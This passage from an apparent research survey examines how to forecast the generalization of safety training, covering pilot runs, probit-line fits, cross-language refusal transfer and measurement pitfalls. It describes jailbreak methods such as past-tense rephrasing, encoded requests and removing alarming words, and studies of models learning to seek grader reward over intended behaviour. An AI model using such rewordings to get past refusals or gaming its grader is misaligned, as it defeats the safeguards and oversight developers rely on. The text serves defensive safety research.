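A model might be able to predict how training would change it, so a developer could ask it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried this with 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and willingness to comply with harmful requests. They asked three models whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. They then fine-tuned each model on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed.

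The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at 64%. The rank correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's predictions and the actual changes was only 0.23. Claude's forecasts reached about 0.35, even though it made the same forecasts for all three models. So there was little sign that the models had useful private knowledge of themselves.

Making the untrained model act out the trait worked better. Hunter and colleagues instructed the models to show one trait and measured the others, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the effects of fine-tuning. Showing eight examples of the trait in the prompt was much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.16 for the chat version.

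These were mostly side effects, but some came from training that a developer might well intend as an improvement. Training models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude had predicted the opposite when told to reason from human psychology.

A more ambitious proposal is to train the model to make these predictions. It would work as follows:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model on many small datasets.
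2. Record how each copy answers questions on other subjects.
3. Show the original model a few examples from one dataset and a question on another subject, and train it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.

Fifty copies tested on fifty subjects would provide 2,500 pairs to learn from. The developer could then show the model a few examples from a new dataset and see how it answers, without another training run. The initial training takes a lot of compute, but every later forecast would reuse it.

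The predictor must itself generalize to new kinds of data. If all fifty datasets contain bad advice, it can predict them all correctly by learning that training on bad advice generalizes, without learning anything about refusals.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* trained forecasters to predict, among other things, whether a reasoning model would give the same answer if asked again. The forecasters worked on new variants of a familiar dataset without further training, but for an entirely different dataset they needed up to 600 more training steps on examples from it. A forecaster of safety training might similarly need outcomes from any new kind of safety data, and each outcome would require a training run.

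The proposal could still be useful to a developer who revises one safety dataset many times, since they mostly need forecasts for variants of it. But anyone testing such a predictor should hold out whole kinds of dataset, including data meant to improve safety, because success on another set of bad advice would be little evidence that the predictor works on the harder cases.

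## Predicting from small pilot runs and earlier models

A pilot run might use a tenth of the full run's data, a smaller model or fewer training steps. Results from earlier models can also be used for prediction, without any new training. Both are useful only if their results are consistently related to those of the full run. The first strong evidence of such a relationship came from image recognition.

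### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on images like its training data and on images from a different source. The models usually did worse on the second test, but their accuracy on the first predicted their accuracy on the second almost perfectly. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997 across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, two collections of small labelled photographs. It was 0.984 for satellite images, where the second test used images from later years and counted only accuracy in the worst-performing region.

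These relationships are closest to straight lines after a probit transform. The probit of a rate $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 16% has a probit of about −1. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 97.7% to 99.9% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 84%. The line is

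$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another domain. With an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.4 and slope $\beta$ of 0.6, the conversion works like this:

| In-domain rate | Its probit | −0.4 + 0.6 × probit | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.0 | 16% |
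| 50% | 0 | −0.4 | 34% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.2 | 58% |

Miller and colleagues found that models trained with little compute fell on the same line as models trained with much more. They trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both tests, but the models stayed on the line. They also stayed on it when the researchers changed the model's size, the training settings or the length of training. A developer could therefore fit the line with small models and use it to make predictions about a large one. This relationship is much more regular than the loose bound in the section on distance would suggest.

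In some tasks, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data don't follow a single line. In one test, models learned to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals. Those that were 95% accurate on images from these hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs for each model didn't remove the variation. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one group would have given wrong forecasts for the other.

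*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on other data. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on some irrelevant detail of the example, which may lead to errors on unfamiliar data. Safety datasets often contain wrong labels, and noise is the suspected reason that random examples from BeaverTails made models less safe in the DataRx experiments. A developer using uncleaned data should therefore be wary of assuming that higher in-domain accuracy means higher accuracy elsewhere.

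Fitting a line normally requires graded answers from the unfamiliar domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for image models, how often two models agree with each other also tends to follow a line, which a forecaster can use to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. The method might reduce the grading needed for refusals, but two models trained on English refusals could easily agree with each other in Swahili and both be wrong.

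### The same pattern in unsafe advice

Mukherjee and colleagues applied this approach to language models in November 2026, in the study of unsafe and sycophantic answers introduced in the first section. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3, OLMo 3, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the rest. To teach unsafe behaviour, they trained the models on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a novice skateboarder is told that it's best to skip protective gear. They then measured unsafe answers in the training domain and in five others, such as cooking and cybersecurity. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and tested on four other domains.

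They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. Some models therefore barely changed, while others showed the trained behaviour almost every time. The researchers pooled the five models and fitted one line for each pair of domains. All 14 lines in their main analysis had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

A line can fit existing results well and still predict new ones badly, so they also tested it on models left out of the fit. In a harder version of the test, they left out whole model families, removing both Qwen models together.

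| Result (median) | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$, line fitted to each model separately | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| $R^2$, predicting a left-out model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| $R^2$, predicting a left-out family | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Error in the predicted rate, left-out model | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Error in the predicted rate, left-out family | 11.2 points | 10.6 points |

The $R^2$ values make sycophancy look much more predictable, but the errors in percentage points are nearly the same. This is probably because sycophancy rates varied more between runs, so an error of ten points was a smaller share of the variation. When rates vary little, $R^2$ can be very low even if the errors are modest. For example, OLMo 3's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly changed from run to run. When the researchers left out OLMo 3 and predicted this rate after training on extreme sports, $R^2$ was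 −6.81, although the typical error was only 14.3 points.

Seven of the 50 left-out tests for unsafe advice had a negative $R^2$, which means the line did worse than always guessing the left-out model's own average. That baseline is somewhat unfair to the line, because a real forecaster wouldn't know the average in advance. But the wide range of learning rates makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach, because it is easy to tell a model that has barely changed from one that gives dangerous advice nearly every time. Two drafts of a safety dataset would probably produce much more similar models, and an error of ten points could easily hide the difference between them.

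### What moves a model off the line

Most ordinary training choices moved models along the line. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the slope changed by at most 0.13 with either weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the original weights. Training more gently makes a bad behaviour spread less, but the model also learns less in the training domain.

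The slope for unsafe advice did depend on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. Training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For OLMo trained on medical advice and tested on questions about extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the full model and 0.69 for the last three.

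They also compared pairs of runs with nearly the same in-domain rate. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only about 2 points. But where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, the median reduction was 28 points. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. They don't know why depth matters for one behaviour and not the other.

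This suggests that LoRA across all layers is a reasonable way to save money on pilot runs. Training only the last few layers also saves money, but it could make a behaviour seem to spread less than it would in the full run. A developer testing whether refusals spread might then reject a good dataset.

The training algorithm may matter even more. Mukherjee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In the comparison of preference-training methods described earlier, KTO did slightly better than PPO on prompts like the training data but far worse on unfamiliar ones, so a single rising line can't fit both algorithms' results. A pilot should therefore use the same algorithm as the full run, and a developer who switches algorithms needs to fit a new line.

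### From bad advice to refusals

Nobody has shown that refusals follow such lines, so anyone using one to forecast safety training is extrapolating from harmful behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Most of these lines fitted well too, and training later layers again gave shallower slopes. It is mildly encouraging that the pattern isn't limited to harmful behaviour, though reading comprehension is quite different from deciding what to refuse.

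Two studies give more direct evidence that good behaviour can spread. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios meant to teach traits such as truthfulness improved results on many other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own training data. The model improved in domains they left out of training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad persona.

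They got much weaker results with two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve these models, and that newer models had less room to improve. A developer who ran the pilot on GPT-OSS-20B alone would have overestimated how much the same data would help these two models. STAR-1 had a similar pattern, with the smallest model gaining the most.

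A line may help here if the starting rates differ but the relationship between domains is the same. The developer would still need a separate line for each target. A line relating English chat to Swahili chat gives no information about agents, and a developer can't calibrate a line for a kind of request nobody has thought to test. Lines from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models.

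The grader's instructions also matter. Mukherjee and colleagues had answers from the medical and do-it-yourself tests graded with two sets of instructions. The share labelled unsafe was 25.4% with one set and 4.3% with the other. Both sets produced approximately straight lines, but a forecaster who fitted a line to rates from one set and applied it to rates from the other would get badly wrong predictions.

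The most serious limit for comparing safety datasets is that each line comes from one kind of training data. The researchers changed the number of examples but didn't, for instance, add jailbreaks to a dataset of plain requests. Adding them might reduce failures on disguised requests without changing failures on plain ones. That would move the model off the old line, which is what a developer hopes better data will do. An old line could still be a useful baseline, because a pilot run with far fewer failures than the line predicts suggests that the new examples have improved transfer.

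If refusals followed a line with a slope below 1, in-domain tests would understate out-of-domain failure rates by a larger factor as models got safer. On the invented line above, an in-domain failure rate of 1% corresponds to an out-of-domain rate of 3.6%. Lowering the in-domain rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the out-of-domain rate only threefold, to 1.2%.

### What a short reinforcement learning run can miss

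A pilot can also mislead if it gives the model too little practice, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn only from answers it produces. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in simple games where an agent opens chests. A familiar tool such as a key usually works, and when it fails the agent should switch to something else. Training generally taught the agent to switch when this was worthwhile, closing 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible strategy. But when successful switches were rare during training, the agent relied more on its usual choice and did worse than before training.

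Suppose safety training is meant to teach a model to refuse one part of a request and help with the rest, and the model does this well in one answer out of 10,000 before training. Samyani and Jozdien's training used 100 steps with 512 answers each, so in those 51,200 answers the good behaviour would appear about five times if its rate stayed the same. A pilot a tenth as long would have a 60% chance of never producing it. The pilot could then teach the model to refuse everything, even though the full run might have taught it to refuse only the part it should.

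The developer can reduce this risk by sampling answers before training and checking how often the desired behaviour occurs. If it is very rare, a few supervised examples could make it common enough to reinforce. Without them, the pilot's result may depend mostly on whether the model happens to produce the behaviour during training.

The same sample can help predict side effects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how a trait's average changes under selection. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward $w$, the average of a trait $z$ changes by

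$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is positive if answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards. The second term measures changes in the trait itself as it passes from one round to the next. Suppose 20% of answers include a lecture about ethics, and these get an average reward of 0.8 while the rest get 0.5. The average reward is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.56$, and the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.048$. If the second term is zero, the share of answers with a lecture rises by $0.048 / 0.56$, or 8.6 percentage points, to 28.6%. This happens even if the grader rewards only refusals and the lectures just tend to accompany them.

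The researchers tested the equation on features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics, with rewards only for correct answers. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which made the second term zero. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start tended to become stronger, and those that correlated negatively tended to become weaker. The size and timing of the changes varied, so the initial correlations predict the direction of a change better than its size. In ordinary training the second term isn't zero, which makes even the direction less certain.

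### More variety can favour reward seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) raises a different concern about adding diversity. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One of these is reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

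An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* helps explain why. It sorts a model's answers into those that involve reward seeking and those that use a habit suited to the particular task. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking answers, and let $r_s$ and $r_h$ be the average rewards for reward seeking and for habits. The share then changes roughly as in the replicator equation, another formula from biology:

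$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_s - r_h)$$

Reward seeking becomes more common during training as long as it gets more reward than task-specific habits do. But the model gets better at whatever it practises, so a habit can catch up, perhaps quickly if the model practises 10,000 answers on one task. If the same 10,000 answers cover 100 tasks, each habit gets only about 100 of them. Practice at working out what a grader wants may carry over from task to task, in which case spreading the training over more tasks would slow reward seeking much less than it slows the habits.

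In the simulations, reward seeking could win even when it was initially rare, if there were enough environments. The rarer it was, the more environments it needed. This result depends on the assumptions that reward seeking earns more on average at the start and transfers between tasks at least as well as the habits do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't make reward seeking more effective there, which it says is probably unrealistic.

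Readers of the post raised two objections. First, the post's model doesn't penalize learning an extra skill, so it may overestimate reward seeking when the AI needs the ordinary task skill anyway. Second, many general skills, such as arithmetic, also work across many tasks but have nothing to do with graders. The argument therefore gives stronger support for the claim that variety favours general strategies than for the claim that reward seeking will be the one the AI learns.

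Experiments on whether reinforcement learning increases reward seeking have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. It used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested the prediction about variety, which would require comparing runs with different numbers of environments but the same compute.

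The risk in safety training is another version of the "saferous" puzzle. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse whatever the grader would mark as harmful" produce the same behavior wherever the grader is right. Training data usually includes more topics, languages and formats because the variety makes it harder for a model to succeed with narrow rules such as "refuse in English". But variety doesn't help separate the two general rules if the same grader scores every environment. A pilot would show excellent transfer whichever of the two the model learned, because its out-of-distribution tests normally use a similar grader.

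This is a reason to include cases where the grader's preferences and the intended behaviour differ, and to have people check the answers, but not a good reason to avoid varied data, since narrow rules cause failures too. Another way to check a pilot is Højmark and colleagues' method, which tests whether the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The prediction applies specifically to reinforcement learning, because in supervised fine-tuning the model imitates fixed answers and gains nothing by guessing what a grader wants.

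### When a pilot is worth running

The main advantage of a pilot is that it can reveal effects that none of the faster methods account for, such as the difference between KTO and PPO. It also needn't take much longer than they do, since a pilot on a fifth of the data should take about as long as MDF, the activation method in the previous section. There is also some evidence that pilots rank datasets correctly. In mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that the results of 1,000-example pilots had a correlation of 0.73 with those of full training.

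Testing can easily cost more than the training. Suppose that two drafts would produce failure rates of 6% and 8%. With $n$ test prompts for each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13}{n}}$$

With 300 prompts this is 2.1 points, about as large as the difference itself. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,300 prompts per draft, and the developer also has to repeat each pilot with several random seeds. Pilots are therefore good for catching large problems, such as a dataset that doubles over-refusal, but using them to choose between two good drafts takes a lot of compute.

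Developers who train models regularly can test their pilot method on several old safety datasets whose full runs they have already evaluated. They run a pilot on each dataset and check whether the pilot results rank the datasets in the same order as the full runs did. Datasets that led to unexpected failures are the most informative to include, because they show whether a pilot would have revealed those failures before the full run.

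## Gaps in wording, encoding and language that later prompts exposed

Researchers have documented several unexpected failures in enough detail to estimate roughly what the faster measures would have shown for them too. In each case, a safety-trained model refused a harmful request in plain English but complied when the same request came in a different wording, encoding or language. No one appears to have computed any of these measures (a diversity score, a coverage count or a distance) on the training data beforehand, and outsiders could not have done so for most commercial models.

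### Ability that extends further than refusal

The usual explanation for these gaps is mismatched generalization, as described in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow instructions in many forms in which it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' clearest case was encoded text, which a simple program can convert to and from ordinary writing. Large models learn some common encodings during pretraining, but the researchers thought safety training was unlikely to include anything so unnatural. They had to infer this because the full training data of the models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, isn't public.

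They took 32 of their test prompts from the red-teaming that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to improve those models. New attacks succeeded on all 32. Some attacks relied on mismatched generalization and others on competing objectives, meaning instructions that make helpfulness conflict with safety. A count of the topics covered by safety training would presumably have put coverage of these requests at or near 100%, since the requests had informed that training.

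Wei and colleagues also warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse, because their abilities would keep spreading to new kinds of input that safety training might not cover. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks of all kinds raised the share of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. Encoded requests had low failure rates, but this may be because the models couldn't decode the requests or the grader couldn't decode the answers.

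This matters for forecasting because if a model is safe from encoded harmful requests only because it can't read them, that protection ends when its successor can. A developer can tell whether a model is refusing or just doesn't understand by sending harmless requests in the same encoding and checking whether it answers them correctly.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together. Checking coverage one technique at a time would miss this, and 20 techniques already make 190 pairs to check.

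### The past-tense gap

Encoded text is obviously unusual, but a much smaller change also defeated refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase each as a question about the past. They allowed up to 20 rephrasings per request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. These are the attack success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge:

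| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |

Allowing 20 attempts accounts for part of the increase, but GPT-4o's rate was already 57% after one attempt. Under a stricter judge, its final rate was 65% instead of 88%. Some of the answers may also have been harmless historical information. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the success rates were 84% and 78%, but the answers were often less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

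They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mix:

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
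| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to remove the failure, but the over-refusal rate depended heavily on how many ordinary conversations were mixed in. The 2% mix had about 19,000 of them and the 30% mix about 900. The researchers measured over-refusal on harmless requests about the same topics, not specifically on questions about the past, so the model could have become worse at answering real history questions than these figures suggest.

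Later models have done better, though unevenly. OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were generally robust but most vulnerable to past-tense wording. OpenAI's o3 resisted that wording better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often failed. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that the weakness persists in models that also handle images. It attributes this to safety data written mostly in the present tense, but gives no count to support the claim.

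A newer version of a model can also be more vulnerable than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1.

Such failures may occur because models learn to react to alarming words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the past tense worked less well for subjects such as harassment, perhaps because those requests contain more obvious warning signs. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found, without using any model, that AdvBench and HarmBench rely too heavily on words with plainly negative associations. When the researchers removed those words but kept the harmful intent, ten models that had seemed safe no longer did.

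The researchers identified a weakness from data alone and then confirmed it on models. They examined test sets, but public test prompts also end up in training sets, as HarmBench's did in the pool for STAR-1. A training set with the same weakness would be as consistent with the rule "refuse alarming words" as with "refuse harmful requests".

### Do refusals carry over to new languages?

Refusals learned in one language often carry over to others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on refusals in each of 11 European languages and tested every version in all 11. Training in English gave the lowest attack success rates across languages, while training in Latvian or Lithuanian gave the highest. Related languages, such as Polish and Czech, gave similar results.

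Transfer also depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on widely used languages alone. Gemma-2-9B then had an attack success rate of 1.16% on a multilingual test, while Qwen3-8B had a rate of 5.88% on the same test and 23.39% on a second test.

The largest experiment with unseen languages gave the most encouraging results. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned harmful English prompts into templates, translated the templates and filled them in for each language. They made harmless versions in the same way. They fine-tuned three chat models on data in 44 languages and then used DPO. Finally, they tested the models on different prompts in those languages and 16 others. These are the average attack success rates, excluding English:

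| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Unseen languages, before | Unseen languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

After training, average rates in the unseen languages were within 1.2 points of those in the trained ones. But ten of the 16 are European, and many have a close relative in the training data (Croatian for Bosnian, Hindi for Urdu). Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without these two exceptions, its average for the unseen languages would be 1.4%.

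Training on a language did not always make Olmo safer in that language either. In Amharic, one of the 44 training languages, the attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo may have understood too little Amharic before training to give a harmful answer, although Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test this. Olmo also refused more harmless prompts in languages other than English, up from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

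The test prompts were written with the same template method as the training data. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new languages and new requests in a familiar format, which is easier than transfer to the prompts Zulu speakers write themselves.

A drop in refusals can also transfer to languages outside the fine-tuning data. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless text in English, Korean and Chinese, and its refusal rate in Swahili fell by 9.3 percentage points. The researchers detected no fall in Swahili with a second dataset.

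### Recognising harm without refusing it

To study why refusals fail in some languages, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text exists in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low, so the models had not become erratic.

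A model might answer a harmful Khmer request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and answer anyway. To find out which, the researchers extracted a "harmfulness direction" from the model's activations in the high-resource languages, similar to the persona vectors used for other traits. A prompt's harm score is its projection onto that direction.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it. The model still answered some prompts, so low scores don't explain every failure.

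Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts survives in each language. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the difference between the average activations in English and $r_\ell$ is the same difference in language $\ell$, the retained share is

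$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

It was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

These two findings are more compatible than they sound, because AUROC depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap, while the retained share compares the gap between their averages with the gap in English. Suppose that English harmless prompts have an average harm score of 0 and harmful ones 10, and that the model refuses anything above 5. In another language the averages are 1 and 2, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then

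$$\text{retained share} = \frac{2-1}{10-0} = 10\%, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2-1}{0.6\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.88$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. The model represents harm well enough to separate most of the prompts, retains only a tenth of the English difference, and refuses almost nothing.

The small negative values that Oppong and colleagues found for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harm scores worked far better than chance in every language. A negative share means that harmful prompts have lower average scores than safe ones, which normally implies an AUROC below 0.5. The two teams used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because both teams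 measured Qwen2.5 at neighbouring layers.

The link to English is also stronger in some languages than in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) added the English refusal direction to a larger Qwen2.5 model's activations. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 43% in Tajik.

Models that reason before answering show a similar disconnect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, studied two such models, which often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt. For prompts in six other languages, they replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning about the English version of the same request. If poor reasoning had caused the failures, this should have lowered the average attack success rate, but it only moved from 16.09% to 16.03% in Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% in the other model. In Nepali, Qwen3-8B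 reasoned safely and then answered unsafely on 6.67% of prompts. These were only about a quarter of its unsafe answers in Nepali, so many failures must have involved flawed reasoning.

These findings are consistent with the good results from the template data. Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues studied models as their developers had released them, while Neuwinger and colleagues added refusals in 44 languages. If a model already represents harm in a language but doesn't act on it, extra training might only need to strengthen the link between the two. Aziz and colleagues found some support for this, as one or two labelled examples of each kind from a new language often let them choose a better cut-off for the harm score. Hausa, one of the two exceptions in the template experiment, also had the weakest link to English in Oppong and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different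 models.

### When a gap is a measurement error

The choice of grader can create a language gap or hide one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with harmful requests in low-resource languages. The attack success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as harmful, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many answers contained no refusal because the model had just translated the request back into English.

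The same problem affects *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), which reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Faruna detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so he would have missed many refusals in Yoruba. He also used only 14 prompts per language, and many of the African-language prompts had a fictional or historical framing that the English ones lacked. The gap is worth investigating, but these figures are not a reliable estimate of its size.

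A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand a request. OpenAI found that this was apparently why the Claude 4 models resisted some requests in low-resource languages. A phrase-matching grader counts a confused answer as a safety failure, while a grader that looks for useful harmful content counts it as a success. A developer who uses old failures to test a forecasting measure therefore has to check that the failures were real.

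### What the measures would have shown

The table gives a rough verdict on each measure. M marks what researchers measured or counted, and R marks reasoning about what a measure would probably have shown.

| Gap | Diversity score | Coverage count | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | No warning (R) | Warning only if it counts tenses (R) | Small with most embeddings, so no warning (R) | GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% to 88% (M) |
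| Harmful requests without alarming words | No warning (R) | Warning from an analysis of wording in two test sets (M) | Unclear (R) | Ten models that had seemed safe no longer did (M) |
| Encoded text | No warning (R) | Warning if it counts formats (R) | Large, so a warning (R) | Many failures in 2023 and low rates in 2026, possibly from incomprehension (M) |
| Low-resource languages in released models | No warning (R) | Warning if it counts languages (R) | Large by words, small with a multilingual embedding (R) | Refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9% (M) |
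| 16 languages missing from the template data | No warning (R) | Warning for all 16 (M) | Large by words, small with a multilingual embedding (R) | Failures came close to those in trained languages, with exceptions such as Zulu and Hausa (M) |

Diversity scores do worst because they are calculated without the target prompts. Distance measures include those prompts but can rank them in the wrong order. Measured by words, a Japanese translation is much farther from an English request than its past-tense version is. Yet Aziz and colleagues' models refused most harmful prompts in high-resource languages, including Japanese, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion remarked that refusal training seemed to generalize better across languages than across tenses. A developer who checked the most distant prompts first would have tested the Japanese translations before the past-tense requests, where the gap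 was. A multilingual embedding avoids this error by placing translations close to the original, but it does the same for Swahili and so misses the gap there.

Coverage counts look best in the table, largely because the person counting can choose what to count. Even then, the count flagged Bosnian and Zulu equally, and it would not have flagged Amharic in Olmo, where training made things worse.

A harm score computed from activations might have done better on languages. A developer planning another round of safety training could run a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts in each language through the current model. The developer would then add training data in the languages where harmful prompts score well below the usual range for refusals. Nobody has tested whether this method predicts the result of training, and it requires a model that already refuses harmful requests in some languages.

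### The risk of hindsight

After 2024, counting tenses was an obvious check. Before then, tense was one of hundreds of properties a developer could have counted, along with spelling, politeness, length, dialect and whether the user claims a profession. Suppose a developer lists 200 such properties and finds that the safety data lacks 150 of them. If refusals fail for six of those 150, only 4% of the warnings from a coverage count are correct. These numbers are invented, because the real ones can't be calculated from the table, which consists mostly of gaps discovered through failures.

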